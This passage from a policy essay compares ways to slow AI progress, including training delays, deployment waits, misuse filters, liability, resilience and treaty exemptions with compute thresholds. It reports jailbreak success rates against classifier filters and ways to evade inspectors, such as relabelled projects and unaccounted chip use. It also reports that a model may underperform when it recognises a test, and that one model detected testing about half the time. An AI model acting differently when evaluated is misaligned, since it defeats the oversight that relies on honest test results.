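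Delaying a pre-training run postpones a rise in *C*, but researchers can keep running experiments, so *R* hardly falls and *S* keeps growing. When the run starts in January, it can use better methods than it would have in November. Anthropic can also keep improving its existing models through reinforcement learning. The lasting loss is mainly that the new model starts helping with research six weeks late.

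Suppose the new model would have made research 6% faster (an invented figure). Researchers who went without it for 42 days would lose about 2.5 days of progress (42 × 0.06). If research had stopped completely, they would have lost close to 42 days.

The estimate depends heavily on the model, and the AI Futures Project says many of the model's values are intuitive guesses. A model in which large pre-training runs mattered more would produce a longer delay. But if a competitor were going to reach the dangerous capabilities first, Anthropic's delay might not postpone them at all.

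Repeated limits do more than a single delay. The AI Futures Project has also estimated the effect of waiting periods, during which a company can't use a new model for capabilities research:

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to one run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all office work |
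| A 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months to the same milestones |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. A waiting period lengthens every cycle in which one model helps to build the next, so the delays add up. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) conclude that a cap on research computing is about as effective as waiting periods, or slightly more so. They favour combining the two, since the cap slows research immediately and waiting periods help more in the long run.

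Even 2 to 3 days is five to eight times the 9-hour delay to general AI that might result if driving companies bought no chips for a year. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that one laboratory's choice about one training run can affect general AI progress more than a year of chip purchases by the entire driving industry.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much delay is needed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible while negotiating with China. He expects that learning to make superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead. A delay of a few months could be very valuable for extra testing and security work if Amodei is right about safety,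 but would mostly be useful for reaching an agreement if Lifland is right.

Voluntary pauses are also hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can confirm when the run starts. Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, which is decent evidence that the delay is real because a false statement there would carry legal risk, but outsiders still can't verify the dates. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that earlier temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable limits.

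### Staged release and misuse filters

Staged release gives a model to a few trusted users before everyone else. These users can look for dangerous abilities or, if the model is good at hacking, repair their own systems first. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026 and, according to Amodei, probably gave up much of a lead of several months. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

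A misuse filter is usually a separate model that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. The best public evidence that filters help comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). In a test with 10,000 artificial attempts to get around a model's safeguards, 86% succeeded without the filters and 4.4% with them. The filters also made the model about 24% more expensive to run. In a later public challenge, four participants still got through all eight levels. Filters also can't protect a model whose weights anyone can download, since users can run it without the filters.

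Delaying release has little direct effect on general progress, because a laboratory can use an unreleased model in its own research, as Anthropic does. ChinaTalk therefore doesn't count release delays as slowing AI. Delays could slow Chinese laboratories, which would have to wait longer for new American models to learn from. In ChinaTalk's example, American companies hold their models for an extra six months. If learning from those models is worth about six months of progress to China, the gap between American and Chinese models might hardly change.

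### Dangerous data and tools

Some rules cover only the data, software or materials that a particular harm requires. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check the customer's identity. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that the United States recently adopted a national policy for this kind of screening. Screening can stop a hazardous order whether the customer designed the sequence with a general-purpose model, a specialised tool or no AI at all.

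Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, as the makers of Evo 2 did. This reduces what one model knows, but there is less evidence that it reduces harm.

Such rules have almost no effect on general AI progress, because a general-purpose model needs very little of this material. This helps anyone who wants to reduce biological risk without giving up other uses of AI.

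### Liability

Liability makes companies pay for harm they cause, which gives them a reason to prevent it. Amodei argues that new AI laws should leave existing liability in place, and that obeying those laws shouldn't protect a company from being sued. He also thinks liability alone isn't enough.

Under a common test of negligence, a company has been careless if it skipped a precaution that cost less than the harm it would have prevented on average. With *B* as the cost of the precaution, *p* as the chance of harm without it and *L* as the size of the harm, the company should take the precaution when:

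*B* < *p* × *L*

This gives a company little reason to prevent a catastrophe that it could never pay for. Suppose a $1 billion precaution would remove a 0.1% chance of $10 trillion in damage. It would prevent $10 billion of harm on average, so it would be worth buying. But a company with assets of $100 billion can't pay more than that, so its own expected loss is only $100 million, and it saves money by skipping the precaution.

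Lawsuits seem more likely to change particular products than the pace of research. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and within days the company announced parental controls for ChatGPT. The timing suggests the lawsuit or its publicity influenced the announcement, though OpenAI may already have been working on the controls.

Liability can also push useful products off the market. In the early 1980s, lawsuits over a whooping cough vaccine led several American manufacturers to stop selling it. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund that compensated injured people without requiring them to prove fault. A robotaxi company could face a similar problem if juries punished its rare crashes much more heavily than the more frequent crashes of human drivers.

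### Making society more resilient

Resilience means reducing the harm people can do with AI, or recovering from it faster. It includes repairing software, monitoring for new diseases and keeping backup systems for hospitals and power grids. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls it the most neglected defence against AI risks. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) includes it among the measures worth taking even if automated AI research turns out to be less dangerous than people fear.

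Cryptography is a current example. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found weaknesses in some encryption, and an organisation that replaces that encryption protects its new communications from anyone who discovers those weaknesses. A limit on American models wouldn't protect them from a foreign laboratory that did.

Scher and colleagues object that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker so strongly that no affordable defence exists. Even where defenders eventually have the advantage, they may need years to put defences in place everywhere. Resilience therefore seems most useful against people who misuse AI, where each repair removes a known method of attack. It is much less certain to work against an AI system more capable than the defenders, the main danger the MIRI draft addresses.

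### Who decides on exemptions

The version of the treaty on If Anyone Builds It names self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations as possible exemptions. The treaty's Executive Council could authorise an exemption by a two-thirds vote, provided the agency's director considered the activity safe. The exemption could allow training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or give presumed approval to runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

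In Scher and colleagues' draft, the council starts with only the United States and China as members, and both must agree to its decisions. If that rule applied to exemptions, either country could block one that would help the other's car industry. They might also trade exemptions, each accepting a doubtful project of the other's.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposed a different boundary in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would stop developers from building AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, but encourage tools that lack at least one of the three. This would allow robotaxis, which are autonomous and drive well but aren't general, and systems that only predict protein structures. An AI agent that can do nearly any office job would come much closer to the boundary.

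Aguirre also proposed a limit on training computation, but set it at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the threshold in the MIRI ban. He would also limit running a model to 10²⁰ operations per second. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. Developers who could show that a system was weak, narrow or passive would get more lenient treatment.

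His approach has the advantage that nobody has to list the permitted industries in advance. A general-purpose model trained for a hospital would still count as general, even though medicine is a benign purpose. But generality comes in degrees, and his much higher computation limit would leave room for very capable models. The MIRI draft would stop more of the general research, though it would rely more on exemptions to keep useful specialised work going.

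### Training computation compared with the thresholds

How many specialised systems would need an exemption depends on their size. A common approximation for a language model is:

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens, the small pieces that developers divide text and images into. Waymo and Tesla don't publish totals for the models in their cars, so the driving entry below assumes a model with 3 billion weights and the 900,000 driving questions that Mao and colleagues collected, at 1,000 tokens each. The figures for the biological models are approximate.

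| System | Training computation | Treatment in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a small general model for driving | 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | Free |
| AlphaFold 3 (structures of biological molecules) | 4 × 10²² FLOP | Monitored |
| ESM3, largest version (proteins) | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned without a carve-out |
| Evo 2, largest version (DNA) | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned without a carve-out |
| DeepSeek-R1 (general) | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
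| gpt-oss-120B (general) | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

The treatment column applies to new training runs of the same size, since the draft wouldn't ban existing models. The largest biological models used nearly as much computation as some general ones, so no single threshold could allow the biological models and comfortably exclude the general ones. A biological model's size is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

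Fine-tuning a model for driving takes hundreds of times less compute than the lowest amount a developer would have to report, so a car company could adapt an existing general-purpose model without an exemption. It would need an exemption to train a large new model, such as a successor to Genie 3 that simulates roads more accurately, and granting that would be more dangerous.

### How exemptions could leak

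An exemption weakens a limit on AI if the work it allows advances general AI. Driving data alone seems unlikely to contribute much to such advances, because it did little to improve general ability in the experiments.

Waymo's software already uses general models, including Gemini and Genie 3. If the company could train the next version of such a model under an exemption for driving, it would get a better general model as well as a better car. The exemption would be much safer if it covered only the later, specialised stages of training and required developers to start from models that existed before the treaty.

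A developer could train a model with 70 billion weights on about 24 billion more tokens without exceeding 10²² FLOP. That is plenty for specialised work in medicine or driving, but a laboratory might also use it to improve the model's reasoning. The low limit on further training restricts such improvements but does not prevent them.

**Relabelled projects.** A laboratory could describe general research as work on cars. Xiaomi's MiMo-Embodied shows how hard it might be to tell the difference. It was openly a study of driving and robots, but its training also included general data and reasoning practice, and the model improved at academic questions.

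Inspectors could test an exempted model and its predecessor on unrelated tasks, such as chemistry and programming, and withdraw the exemption if the newer model did better. These tests might not be enough on their own, because a model could perform worse when it recognises a test. According to 80,000 Hours, Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. Inspectors could also examine the training code and data. The draft helps them by allowing monitored runs to use only methods on an approved list.

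**Shared chips.** Tesla's 115-megawatt Cortex 2 cluster has enough power for roughly 80,000 H100s or their equivalents, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and other equipment. At half their theoretical speed, these chips could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in about seven hours.

Inspectors would have to watch such a cluster almost continuously. Even if they could account for its use with the 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope to achieve at general AI companies, the unexplained 6% would be enough to complete a banned training run in about five days. Limiting exempted companies to smaller clusters, or making them use chips in a shared facility under international supervision, would give inspectors much more time to notice such a run.

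A driving company might discover a more efficient way to train any large network. Even if it were exempt from the training limit, it might still have to follow the research rules, which cover improvements to methods used for frontier models. Those rules also cover more efficient AI chips, so Tesla could need permission to work on its AI5 chip even if it didn't need permission for its cars. Inspectors would have to stop useful methods from spreading without preventing engineers from fixing faults in the cars.

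Methods that leaked from exempt work would matter more under a halt than they do today, because few others would be discovering them. An exemption for adapting existing models to driving or medicine would probably leak little, but one that allowed large new training runs could undo much of the halt's effect unless inspectors had continuous access to the chips, code and data.

### Differential technology development

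In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed slowing the development of dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. This idea, which later writers call differential technology development, is behind many exemptions. The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if all of them will arrive eventually. For example, a vaccine is much more useful before an outbreak than after it.

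A simple way to express this is to measure how long people are exposed to a danger without protection:

*W* = *t*ₚ − *t*_d

*t*ₚ is when the protection becomes available and *t*_d is when the danger does. If a project brings the protection forward by *a* days and the danger forward by *b* days, it changes *W* by *b* − *a*, so it helps if *a* is larger than *b*. A better system for screening DNA orders probably meets this condition easily. A better general-purpose model might bring both dates forward, and nobody can be confident which date would move further.

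The main objection is that people often can't tell protective technology from dangerous technology in advance. The same software can design medicines or poisons, and skill at finding security flaws helps both defenders and attackers. People may still disagree in hindsight, as Christiano and Habryka did about RLHF after ChatGPT's release.

Officials also depend on companies for much of their information, and every company has a reason to call its work protective. The objection is weaker for technologies with a narrow purpose. Nobody can do much harm with better hospital ventilation, and self-driving cars seem to bring general AI forward by hours at most while preventing serious injuries. Governments can act on such clear cases without classifying every technology correctly.

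### Sector limits and the alternatives compared

The ratings below are judgements based on evidence that varies widely in quality. "Leakage" means how easily people could avoid a measure or continue the restricted work elsewhere.

| Measure | Effect on general progress | Effect on specific hazards | Lost benefits | Leakage | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or limit in one sector, such as robotaxis | Probably hours; could be a slight speedup | Strong for harms from that product, weak for other AI risks | High if the product is safer than what it replaces | High from a city ban, since companies move | Easy, because the product is visible |
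| Cap on training computation | Potentially years, if many countries join and algorithms don't catch up | Moderate; small biological tools escape | High: no larger general models, and fewer large scientific ones | Moderate, growing as algorithms improve | Fairly easy for large runs, hard for small ones |
| Chip export controls | Small worldwide, larger in the targeted country | Weak, since users can still obtain models | Moderate for the targeted country and chip makers | Moderate, through smuggling and copying | Moderate |
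| Restrictions on research | Potentially large; a rough estimate of a year for a 15% cap on research computing | Moderate, where the research itself is hazardous | High if the rules cover basic methods | High, because ideas travel easily | Hard for ideas, easier for computing power |
| One company's training pause | Days for a six-week delay while other research continues | Moderate if the company uses the time to improve security | Small | High, since competitors can continue | Hard without outside inspectors |
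| Staged release and misuse filters | Small, because laboratories can use models internally | Moderate to strong for misuse by ordinary users | Small to moderate: delays and blocked legitimate requests | High where similar models have public weights | Moderate; outsiders can test filters |
| Rules on dangerous data or tools | Almost none | Strong where a harm requires a particular material or dataset | Small if the rules are narrow | Moderate, through foreign suppliers or copied data | Moderate; easier for orders than for data |
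| Liability | Small and uncertain | Moderate for ordinary harm, weak for catastrophes | Can be high if companies withdraw useful products | Moderate, since companies can't pay for the largest harms | Hard where the cause of harm is unclear |
| Resilience | Almost none | Strong for some known attacks, weak where attackers have the advantage | Very small, apart from the cost | Low, since protection works whoever built the AI | Fairly easy for repairs, hard for unknown threats |
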